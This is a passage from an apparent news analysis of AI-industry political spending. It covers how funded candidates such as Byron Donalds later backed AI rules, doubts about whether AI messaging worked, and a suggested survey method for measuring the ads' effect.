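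Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee that the candidate will support the donor's policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main recipients of its help, called for federal "guardrails". The network may still get what it wants in Congress, where blocking a law takes far fewer votes than passing one. Its spokesman said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

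The elections provide much less evidence about opinions of AI, partly because many of the networks' advertisements never mentioned it. Some people in the business doubt that the messages about AI worked. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that the appeal to "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both relied on results and polls and did not compare people who had seen the messages with people who hadn't. A researcher could still make that comparison by surveying neighbouring counties in different television markets, where only one of the two received the advertisements.
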